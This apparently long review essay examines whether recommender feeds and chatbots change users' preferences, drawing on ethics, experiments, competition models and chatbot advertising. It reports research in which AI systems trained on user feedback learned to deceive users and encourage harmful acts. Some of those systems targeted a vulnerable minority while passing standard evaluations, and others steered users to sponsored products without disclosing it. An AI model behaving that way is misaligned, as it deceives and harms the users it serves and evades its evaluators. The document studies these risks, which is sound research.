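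Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, defends an interactional objection that doesn't require anyone to intend manipulation. Graff thinks online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. The wrong is therefore a kind of negligence. For Graff, an autonomous person can respond to good reasons, and the reasons she acts on fit her wider commitments and plans. The cook has a clear complaint on this view, because the feed encouraged her to act on reasons cut off from her plan to learn a skill. But the seriousness of negligence normally depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, so both still matter on Graff's view.

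### How small effects give large power

Influence that rarely changes any one person can still change what a group does. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. Suppose ten million people vote, and one candidate is due to win by 5.02 million votes to 4.98 million. If targeted messages persuade one in 200 of the leading candidate's supporters to switch, about 25,000 people change their votes and the other candidate wins. Each supporter had a 0.5% chance of switching, and none of them cast a deciding vote.

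Benn and Lazar add that this kind of influence exploits people's failure to coordinate. A shopper who picks a product because it carries Amazon's Prime badge may benefit slightly. When millions do the same, rival shops close and Amazon's power over retail grows. The shoppers might have rejected this outcome if asked as a group.

One objection is that rival campaigns can buy the same tools, so their effects may largely cancel out. That would limit the power of advertisers more than that of the platform. A platform that changed its ranking to favour one side would face no opponent with equal access to its users. A natural measure of the platform's power is performative power, which is how much a firm could change people's behaviour.

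Benn and Lazar think that automated influence can damage democracy even when it doesn't work. People tend to believe that it sways others but not themselves, and it is hard to argue in good faith with fellow citizens who seem to be under someone else's control. The companies know more than anyone else about how well their influence works, which Benn and Lazar compare to a contaminated water supply that only one private company can test. They also hold that the worst manipulators online are other people, such as those who spread conspiracy theories, and that feeds trained for engagement send them an audience.

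*Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) describes a related argument that doesn't depend on any change in behaviour: the unequal relationship between platforms and users is objectionable in itself, and may even be a form of domination. Political philosophers often explain domination through the example of a slave who has a kind master but is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. The argument is much weaker if the platform couldn't affect people much even if it tried, so evidence still matters.

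### If conversational systems are more persuasive

Benn and Lazar wrote before chatbots were in wide use, and Lazar has since limited the claim that effects on individuals are weak. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025), he and his co-authors still call stochastic manipulation "usually harmless at the individual level". But they expect stronger effects from "platform agents", AI agents that carry out tasks for users while a platform controls them. Existing recommenders rely on statistical patterns across billions of people, but a platform agent could know its user as well as a close friend does and influence her by expressing approval or disapproval of her tastes.

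Early evidence supports the distinction. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot had instructions to promote such books, against 22% when a search page merely ranked them near the top.

If chatbots succeed this often, Benn and Lazar's reasoning implies that manipulation by chatbots can be a much more serious wrong to each person. Low odds of success would no longer lessen the wrong. Low stakes still would when the choice is about a free book, but the stakes are high for the man deciding whether to leave his job for a restaurant. Research on advertising suggests that he would be harder to sway than someone choosing a book, but it may not apply to an adviser he has come to trust. The structural objection would still hold and probably grow stronger, since a company that can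 reliably persuade individuals also has more power over groups. However, the claim that individual complaints are secondary would fail.

### Why consent cannot settle the matter

Benn and Lazar argue that users' agreement to a company's terms, which companies often cite in answer to objections, does little to justify the practice, because each person's choice depends on what others choose. Suppose a service lets people share all their behavioural data, share only the minimum needed to use it, or stay away. Once perhaps a fifth of users share everything, a model trained on their data can make sensitive inferences about the rest from details they can't avoid sharing, such as their browser and internet address. Sharing the minimum then protects nobody, so the only real alternative is to stay away, and many people need the internet for work. Benn and Lazar assume that consent doesn't count morally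 when people have no reasonable alternative to giving it.

The argument works better for data than for feeds. If the video company offered a feed in date order, the cook could choose it and avoid being steered, whatever other users did. But her choice would barely reduce the company's power over everyone else, and it could still influence what the people around her want and how they vote.

Benn and Lazar conclude that societies must decide collectively how data flow and who controls the means of prediction, but they admit that they have no attractive way to do it. They think giving national governments the same access would be even worse, because states already have so much power over people. Breaking up the largest companies might make it harder to enforce common standards and could start a race to the bottom. Even replacing engagement as the objective would require someone to decide what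 information is good for people. They call the result a crisis of legitimacy, because solving these problems takes more central power and nobody yet has a rightful claim to it.

Kapoor and colleagues instead propose giving users some power to counter platforms through "agent advocates", AI agents that act only for the user and run on her own device or in a private cloud. The cook's advocate could collect videos from several apps and show her the ones that teach cooking. This too requires collective action, including public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking such agents. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent acts only for its user, that many users may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and that companies selling advocates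 will face the same temptations as platforms. For example, an advocate trained to maximise subscription renewals could steer the cook just as the feed did.

Reducing concentrated power would not resolve all her complaints. A start-up with 5,000 users has almost no power over society, but its feed could still lead her from recipes to quarrels. So could a feed that voters had approved because most people enjoyed it.

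## Evidence on whether trained systems change what people want

Suppose a video app predicts what a cook will watch better after three months than it did at the start. The app may have learned what she already liked, her tastes may have changed for other reasons, or the app may have changed them. The company's records are a poor guide to which of these happened, because they contain only the videos the app showed her and how she reacted.

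*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* illustrates the difficulty with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both. Suppose it then shows them articles about national politics, and a year later both read them avidly. No one could tell from the clicks that Alice was already interested in politics, while the recommender may have created Bob's interest.

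Researchers can get around this by deciding at random who uses a system. In an invented example, people rate their interest in celebrity gossip from 0 to 10. Among those who get a personalised feed, the average rises from 3.0 to 4.2 over three months. Among those who get posts in date order, it rises from 3.0 to 3.7, perhaps because of a royal wedding. The effect of the personalised feed is the difference between the two changes:

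(4.2 − 3.0) − (3.7 − 3.0) = 0.5

Without the second group, a researcher would credit the feed with 1.2 points, more than twice its real effect.

A randomised study can show that a system changed people's behaviour, but their preferences may not have changed. For example, people click more on whatever is at the top of a page, and many would stop if it moved down. To test for a change in preferences, researchers would have to take the system away and give the treatment and control groups the same choice, then repeat the test weeks or months later to see whether any change lasted. Hardly any studies have done all of this.

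### Simulated users

Simulations avoid the identification problem because researchers know what each simulated user wants at every moment. But they know this only because they wrote the rules for how the users' preferences change, and real people's preferences may change differently.

The recommender in the user-tampering study showed each simulated user 30 political articles in a row, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others, so showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one immediately reduced expected clicks by 0.3. Drawing on research into polarisation on social media, the researchers added a rule that articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. The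 recommender would therefore get more clicks overall if the right-wing article raised her chance of clicking on each of 15 later left-wing articles by more than 2 percentage points.

With left-wing users, the system trained for clicks learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, since the rule did not affect them. A much cruder recommender that did not try to polarise anyone earned about as many clicks, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy. A system may therefore learn to change its users even when the company gains little from it.

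The experiment shows that standard training can find a way to change people if one exists, but the researchers supplied that way. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated recommenders deliberately rewarded for changing users' political beliefs. Sparr says the work isn't meant to prove that this happens now, or even that current methods make it possible.

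*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and give thumbs up or down. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards the answers the simulated users had liked. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling users that a failed ticket booking had gone through.

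Most of this behaviour is flattery or lying, and the simulated users wanted the drugs before the conversation began. The example closest to steering involved users who were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They produced another example by accident when they filtered out training conversations that a second model judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

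The chatbot learned such behaviour even when few users were susceptible to it. In one test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from clues about their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. The researchers chose the 2% figure, and it is not an estimate of how many real people are like this, but 2% of a billion users would be 20 million people.

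This result also affects how to read experiments on real people. If a system moves 2% of its users by a full point on some scale and doesn't affect the others, the average moves by 0.02 points, which almost any study would report as no effect.

### Records from real products

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that training on users' ratings can change a model in a similar way outside a simulation. But it provides almost no evidence about whether users change, because OpenAI's account is about the chatbot's behaviour, and the company withdrew the update too soon for anyone to observe a slow change in what people wanted.

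Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, looked for changes in users over a much longer period. The study drew on about 51 million ratings of books on Amazon between 1998 and 2018, and asked whether it had become harder for readers to leave a category such as thrillers. It used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which begins with a number for how much a user seems to like a category in a given period:

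c = the sum, over the books she rated, of (how well the book fits the category × her star rating)

Her normal range is the average of her recent values of c, plus or minus two standard deviations. She counts as having changed her preference when c rises above this range and later falls below it. The barrier is the sum of the values of c between those two points. It is high if she gave many thrillers good ratings between her peak of enthusiasm and the clear drop in her interest.

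Among roughly 50,000 users, the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over 20 years. This is consistent with Amazon's recommender gradually making tastes harder to change, but Rystrøm had no comparison group of readers without the recommender, and book publishing, Amazon's customers and their reviewing habits all changed over those 20 years. Because c is calculated from star ratings, the barrier would also rise if reviewers became more generous in general, even if readers could change their tastes as easily as before.

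The measure also leaves out most customers because it covers only people who rated many books and then moved away from a category. A reader who never moved away from thrillers would not appear in it. Ratings are also a small part of the data Amazon's recommender uses, which includes browsing and purchases. Rystrøm concludes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun".

### Experiments on feeds and search results

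*An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) provides the cleanest measurement of a platform's influence. Volunteers used a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random. Moving Google's first result down one place cut clicks on it by about 40%. Google's power to change what its users click on (its "performative power") is therefore at least that large, and some other rearrangement might have a larger effect. But the people who clicked on a different link presumably still wanted the same information, so a firm can have great power over what people do without changing what they want.

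During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to show thousands of Facebook and Instagram users posts in date order for three months, while others kept the usual ranking. Their study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), found that people with the date-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not measurably differ from those of the other users.

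For several years this was the best evidence that feeds have little effect on what people think. An important weakness is that the participants had already used ranked feeds for years. If the ranking had changed their views earlier, switching it off for three months might not change them back.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users of X to a ranked or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the date-ordered feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

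Gauthier and colleagues found no change in which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side, but their experiment is still some of the strongest evidence that a commercial feed can change attitudes. It also shows one way a feed's effect can last even if the change in a person's tastes does not. The feed can alter whom she follows, and those accounts can keep influencing her afterwards. The cook might keep seeing quarrels in a date-ordered feed if she had subscribed to the quarrelling chefs.

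### Chatbots that sell

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that slipped personalised advertisements into its answers. They divided 179 people into six groups. Each group used one of two OpenAI models, with either no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Participants did tasks such as planning a trip or a diet, and received an average of nearly eight advertisements per conversation. About half of those with labelled advertisements said they had not noticed the label. With the better model, GPT-4o, people rated answers with hidden advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. Many participants called the advertisements manipulative when they learned about them.

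In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a later summary for a general audience, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the chatbots "influenced people's choices about products". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because nobody measured what participants bought. Participants reported being influenced, and 27 of them asked the chatbot about an advertised product. Some of the reported influence did not come from advertising, since people in groups that saw no advertisements also said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions. With about 30 people in each group, small differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

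Salvi and colleagues measured people's choices and found that 61% picked a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted such books. The researchers chose a random fifth of the catalogue to sponsor, so the result can't be due to the chatbot learning what people already wanted. Conversation alone made little difference. When the chatbot put the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, only 27% of people picked one. The chatbots' most effective tactics seem to have been raising doubts about the other books and describing those books flatly, though the researchers did not vary the tactics at random. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the 61% figure only to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

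The experiment also approximated Crisp's test of whether people keep a desire once they know how it arose. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between people the chatbot had persuaded and people who had used a search page. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with about one point in the search group.

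Most of those who wanted their book still wanted it after learning about the persuasion, which defenders can cite as evidence. But it was a weak test, because the only alternative was a dollar, and most people had preferred the dollar from the start. It also lasted only a single session of about 11 minutes. Someone who picks one thriller over another on a chatbot's advice has made a different choice, and perhaps formed a new wish to read that book, but her taste in books may not have changed.

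### Chatbots that flatter

Flattery should be most worrying if it pushes people further in the direction they already lean. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found something like this in a task where people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, average confidence in their own guess rose by 5.4 points over three rounds. The paper explains how this can happen even if the user reasons well and the chatbot says nothing false. If the chatbot selects examples that fit her guess, each one looks like confirmation, and she never sees the examples that would prove her wrong.

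Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the worry much more broadly and found the opposite. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing, or judging a public policy. Each person said which way they were leaning and then made a decision, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it, but it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

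Conlon and Schwardmann think people had learned to discount the flattery and still gained useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate. When the researchers instructed it to flatter more, people with opposite leanings converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone. The results may differ from those of the number task because the chatbot there supplied mostly confirming examples, whereas here it also raised some opposing arguments.

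This is a serious result for sceptics, and it fits some other research. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard chatbots on attitudes to four divisive political issues, although chatbots designed to flatter or challenge users sometimes had an effect. But Conlon and Schwardmann measured decisions immediately after short conversations about unfamiliar tasks, whereas the man with the restaurant plan has cared about his idea for months and may return to the chatbot every evening. Their experiment also can't rule out strong effects on a small minority.

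Persuasion that aims to change people's views has clearer effects. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasiveness made some models up to 51% more persuasive, but changes that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. About two fifths of the effect on people's attitudes remained a month later. This is unusually direct evidence that developers can train a system to change people's minds and that part of the change lasts, though the researchers trained for persuasion rather than revenue.

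### Weeks with a chatbot

Two randomised studies come closest to testing whether trained systems change what people want, because they followed people through weeks of use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either talked about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used no chatbot.

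Users of the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of the neutral chatbot's users. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral chatbot's users did, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70).

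An inclination to turn to a chatbot instead of a friend is a preference, so this is evidence that people's wants changed, not just their choices. But the effect is small, and it appeared early and then stayed about the same. If each conversation had pushed people a little further, as in the one-user example, the gap should have kept shrinking. The chatbot also had no memory of earlier conversations, unlike many commercial chatbots, so a product that remembers its users might have a larger effect.

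*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted, or "steered", the internal workings of language models to make them act more or less as if they wanted a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately relationship-seeking models had the strongest effects on enjoyment and attachment. There was no detectable benefit to people's mental or social health after the four weeks.

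The paper describes this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. This result fits the critics' argument better than any other here, because the product made people want it more without making them enjoy it more. It also matters for the choice of training objective, since a company that trained on ratings after each conversation might notice the falling enjoyment, while one that trained on return visits would see only success.

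Both studies have the same two limits as evidence about lasting preferences. First, they measured people during or at the end of the period of use, so the new wants may have faded once people stopped using the chatbots. Second, people came to want more of the chatbot. Neither study shows a chatbot moving people from one interest to another, as the feed moved the cook from recipes to quarrels.

### Choices, attitudes and lasting preferences

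Some people who worry about recommenders have admitted that the evidence of harm was poor. Vendrov and Nixon argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that making recommenders serve their users' values was among the best causes to work on. They originally wrote that existing systems were extremely addictive and had side effects such as political radicalisation. In October 2021, after a reader objected, they added that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

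That judgement needs only modest revision for recommenders. The experiment on X showed that a ranked feed can shift some political attitudes, but the larger one on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. Neither measured the slow change in everyday tastes that critics describe. The evidence about chatbots is newer and stronger, but it can't be assumed to apply to feeds, because they don't engage users in argument.

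The evidence that systems can change choices is strong. In experiments where the items to promote were chosen at random, rearranging search results and having a chatbot promote certain books both had large effects. The evidence on attitudes is mixed. Models used to persuade do change people's views, and part of the change can last at least a month, but ordinary chatbots that flatter have had little or no effect in most tests so far. There is promising evidence of lasting changes in what people want, but it was gathered after only three or four weeks and concerns only the desire for chatbots themselves. No study has properly measured what happens after people stop using them.

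The simulations show that training on feedback can produce systems that try to change people, and the experiments show that some systems succeed. But in most of the experiments, researchers told the system to persuade or flatter, or adjusted it to do so. No public study has run the test suggested earlier, which compares the same commercial system trained with and without credit for its later effects on users, let alone checked what those users wanted some months afterwards. Only the companies have the systems and records to do this easily. Until someone does, critics can be confident that a feed could change what the cook clicks on, but can only suspect that it would make her stop wanting to cook.

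## Whether competition restrains the practice or drives it

If the cook's video app stops teaching her to cook, a rival can offer her recipes, and the risk of losing her might restrain the first company. But the rival also has to win her attention, and quarrels may do that more easily than recipes. Whether competition protects her depends largely on what she can notice and how the companies make money.

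### How rivals can limit a company's power

The most precise argument for restraint comes from Hardt and colleagues, who asked what limits performative power, the amount by which a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. In their model, people adapt to a firm's rule to get something they want. Video makers, for example, change their videos so that a platform will promote them. Adapting costs them money or effort, and nobody will spend more on it than the service is worth to them over their best alternative. If S is that difference, performative power P has an upper limit:

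P ≤ 2·K·S

where K is the most that behaviour can change for each unit of cost.

Suppose a cookery channel earns $1,000 a month if the platform promotes it and could earn $800 elsewhere, so S is $200. Left to herself, its owner would make ten-minute videos, and each minute longer or shorter costs her $50. She will therefore accept any length from six to 14 minutes. The platform can change her videos by at most eight minutes, four in either direction, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a rival offers her $950, S falls to $50 and the limit falls to two minutes.

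A monopolist has the most power when it can set a different rule for each person. Suppose the platform promotes only videos of at least 14 minutes. An owner who naturally makes 13-minute videos adds one minute, but an owner who makes five-minute videos adds none, because nine more minutes would cost $450. With a separate rule for each owner, the platform could get both to add the full four minutes.

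Two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have no power over how their customers behave. Hardt and colleagues' set-up resembles two banks that lend to anyone whose credit score is above a threshold, where borrowers can raise their scores with some effort or expense. Borrowers go to the bank with the lower threshold, so the banks undercut each other until neither could go lower without losing money on bad loans. If one bank then raises its threshold, its customers move to the other and carry on as before. Neither bank can change how borrowers behave, however badly people need loans. Economists have a similar result for prices, in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

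This result depends on real rivalry. Firms that collude, perhaps because the same investors own them, can recover a monopolist's power. Even without collusion, when many firms with the same objective share the users between them, each has too little influence to gain from steering, but people still react to what the firms do together. In the sports example above, a site that took its own influence into account raised fans' chance of clicking from 70% to 77%. Many small rivals would settle near 75%, the level that ordinary retraining reaches, so competition would remove the incentive to steer but leave most of the change in behaviour.

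### Whether the limit applies to tastes

People in this model change their behaviour but not their preferences. They know the cost of each change and compare it with their alternatives. The cook could not do this, because she would not have noticed the cost of any single step from recipes to quarrels. If a change costs people nothing, K is infinite and the formula sets no limit on P. The proof that two competing firms have no power also assumes that K is finite.

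A company that changes tastes can increase S as well. Suppose the cook values her app at $10 a month and its best rival at $9. After three months she values the app at $12, because it can predict which quarrels she likes, and still values the rival at $9, so S has risen from $1 to $3. The company has changed her taste and so weakened the competition that was supposed to restrain it.

Competition might still reduce the incentive to steer by making customers less loyal. In the one-user example, a lasting rise in the user's taste was worth ten times its single-round value to a patient firm. If rivals give her a 10% chance of leaving in each round, the rise is worth only about 5.3 times that value, so the firm has less reason to invest in it. But if the new taste makes her less likely to leave, the firm has an extra reason to create it. And if the same tastes earn the most for every app, rivals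 will push her in the same direction, so using several apps will not protect her much.

Hardt and colleagues' result therefore gives us good reason to expect competition to limit demands that people find burdensome, but much less reason to expect it to limit changes they don't notice.

### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models trained to win customers, votes or attention. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, picked the one they preferred. The simpler of two training methods discarded the losing version and trained the model to write more like the winner. The other method also trained it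 to predict what the audience would say about each version.

The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against the original models, where 50% would be an even match. They also wrote more misleading, inflammatory or harmful text in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of problem that El and Zou examined, although the researchers had told them to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a report of at least 78 deaths to 80. El and Zou call this "Moloch's bargain", meaning competitive success achieved by sacrificing good behaviour.

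Some of the percentage increases sound more alarming than the underlying rates. The 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to at most 2.6%. The one exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%.

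El and Zou also found a commercial gain with human participants, who compared pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. If two shops sold the same goods and customers chose by the pitch alone, the share of a shop that refused to train its model could fall from 50% to 44%, a loss of about one customer in eight. A monopolist that refused would lose only the people who then bought nothing, so competition can make restraint more expensive.

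But a shop could train its model, remove the false claims, and still keep nearly all of the gain in customers. Fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so most of its advantage must have come from the honest ones.

The experiment is also good evidence that training for sales can produce deception as a by-product, but only indirect evidence that competition makes companies steer their customers. Each model was trained on a choice between two of its own drafts, so a monopolist that trained on sales could get the same result. The simulated customers never received the goods, so they could not return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone or warn other buyers, as real customers could. Their tastes also did not change during the experiment.

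### When attention and value differ

Competition rewards whatever makes people choose one company over another. This works well for users if they choose what they value, but many people spend the most time on things they value less. If apps compete for users' time, an app full of quarrels can beat one full of recipes, even among people who would rather learn to cook.

A user might try to correct the system by refusing what she doesn't value. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out how much this would demand of her. In the model, her reflective side decides whether to start watching something, and her impulsive side decides how long she continues. The system learns from her choices and tries to maximise her total viewing time.

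Suppose a quarrel holds the cook for 20 minutes once she starts it, and a recipe holds her for five. If she starts every video, the system does better by showing her quarrels. It does better with recipes only if she starts fewer than a quarter of the quarrels it offers, so that each offer brings in less than five minutes on average. She enjoys quarrels a little, so each time she refuses one, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

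Shirali proves that the effort is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. They can steer the system towards what they value, but other users end up serving its objective. Steering can take considerable foresight, and other people can make it harder. If many users really do prefer quarrels, the system's default suits them, and the cook has more trouble showing that she doesn't.

Shirali considers adding a button that takes a little effort to press and gives the user no direct benefit. Users can press it to show that they want something else without having to stop watching. They then need much less foresight to correct the system. The result assumes that users' interests stay fixed during a session, so it doesn't cover a system that changes what users want before they press the button.

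A rival could offer such a button to attract customers, but whether that pays depends on how the rival earns its money. People are usually calmer when they choose a subscription than when they decide whether to watch another video. Competition for subscriptions is therefore more likely to reward what people value on reflection, though some subscribers will renew out of habit. Competition to sell advertising rewards time spent on the service, which the button would reduce. The spread of advertising to chatbots therefore matters even when the advertisements are honest.

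### Chatbots with a conflict of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models behave when the company's interests differ from the user's. Each model played a travel assistant that could offer two suitable flights, and the sponsor's flight cost almost twice as much as the other. The instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour sponsors. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's liking for a particular brand would not distort the results.

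Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second test, the user asked the assistant to book a flight with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsor's flight anyway in 81 to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the reasoning setting. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's answers. But on average, models that mentioned the sponsor's flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been relatively good at protecting users in the first test, failed to disclose it at least 95% of the time.

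The models differed greatly under the same instructions, so customers could gain by choosing carefully. But they can't reward a company for unbiased advice if they don't know which advice is sponsored, and a traveller who never sees the cheaper flight may be satisfied with the assistant.

Most models recommended the sponsor less often when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite, recommending the sponsor in more than 90% of trials.

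Users may do better by asking for a comparison. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open models, which recommended the sponsor 47% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the rate fell to 1%. In two older OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. Hardt and colleagues' model would predict this, since the table makes the user's alternative visible.

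Comparison shopping helps less when the product itself is harmful. Maier and colleagues also had users describe serious money troubles to assistants instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96%. A price-comparison site might find these users a cheaper loan, but they would be better off without one.

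Nobody had trained these models to earn commissions. Wu and colleagues found that the models responded more consistently to the price of a flight than to the size of the company's commission, which suggests that they were following a hint rather than trying to maximise revenue. The tests therefore show how readily a chatbot will serve a company that asks it to. They don't show what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its sales, or measure any change in what travellers want.

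### Four levels of commercial influence

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) divides advertising in AI systems into four tiers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get fit. In the first tier, product advertising, the chatbot names a particular treadmill. In the second, content framing, it says that a good treadmill is the best way to start, perhaps because the leading manufacturer has paid for this. In the third, behavioural redirection, it sends the user to a shop that sells treadmills. In the fourth, preference shaping, it changes what the user looks for in exercise over many conversations, so that they come to want a treadmill.

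They express the fourth tier as a formula:

P(x | u, c) = the sum, over possible future preferences u′, of P(x | u′, c) · P(u′ | u, c)

Here x is the product, u is what the user wants now and c is the situation. The first factor is the chance that the user chooses the product if her preferences become u′, and the second is the chance that they do. Suppose she would choose the treadmill 30% of the time if she came to prefer exercising at home, and 5% of the time otherwise. If she has a 20% chance of coming to prefer it, her total chance of choosing the treadmill is 10%. If months of conversation raise the 20% to 40%, the total rises to 15%.

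In this example, the chatbot gives a user with any given preferences the same advice as before. An investigator who compared single answers with and without the commercial influence would find nothing wrong, and would have to follow users over time to detect the influence. Qiu and Mei say that direct evidence of commercial preference shaping in real products is still limited. They expect the practice to be a particular risk with AI agents that remember their users, because a brand association stored in an agent's memory could affect every later conversation.

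Companies would find this tier difficult to sell. Advertisers usually pay for views or clicks, and a gradual change in someone's preferences produces neither at the time. Qiu and Mei suggest that the nearest existing model is the long-term brand campaign, which television advertisers have measured with surveys for decades. This difficulty may protect users for a while, but a company that trains its own system on long-run revenue can profit from preference shaping without finding a buyer for it.

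### What chatbot companies promise

Competition over trust could keep companies in the first tier, where people can at least see the advertisements. In May 2026, Qiu and Mei collected the main services' official positions and found that services with paid advertising generally labelled it and kept it separate from the answer.

| Service | Position in May 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below answers on the Free and Go plans; OpenAI says they do not influence answers |
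| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below answers, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within AI-written search summaries |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use chats to personalise advertisements on its other services |
| Perplexity | Products for sale, but companies cannot pay to appear among them |
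| Claude | No advertisements, no influence from advertisers on answers and no unrequested product placement |

Advertising has spread quickly since then. OpenAI began testing it in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October it was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Gemini app had no documented advertising in May, but Google is preparing to add it. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to develop advertisements matched to several messages in a conversation.

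OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out rules that go beyond labelling advertisements. Advertisers can't see users' conversations or alter ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI doesn't place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free plan can remove advertisements by accepting fewer messages and features. OpenAI also says, "We don't optimize for time spent."

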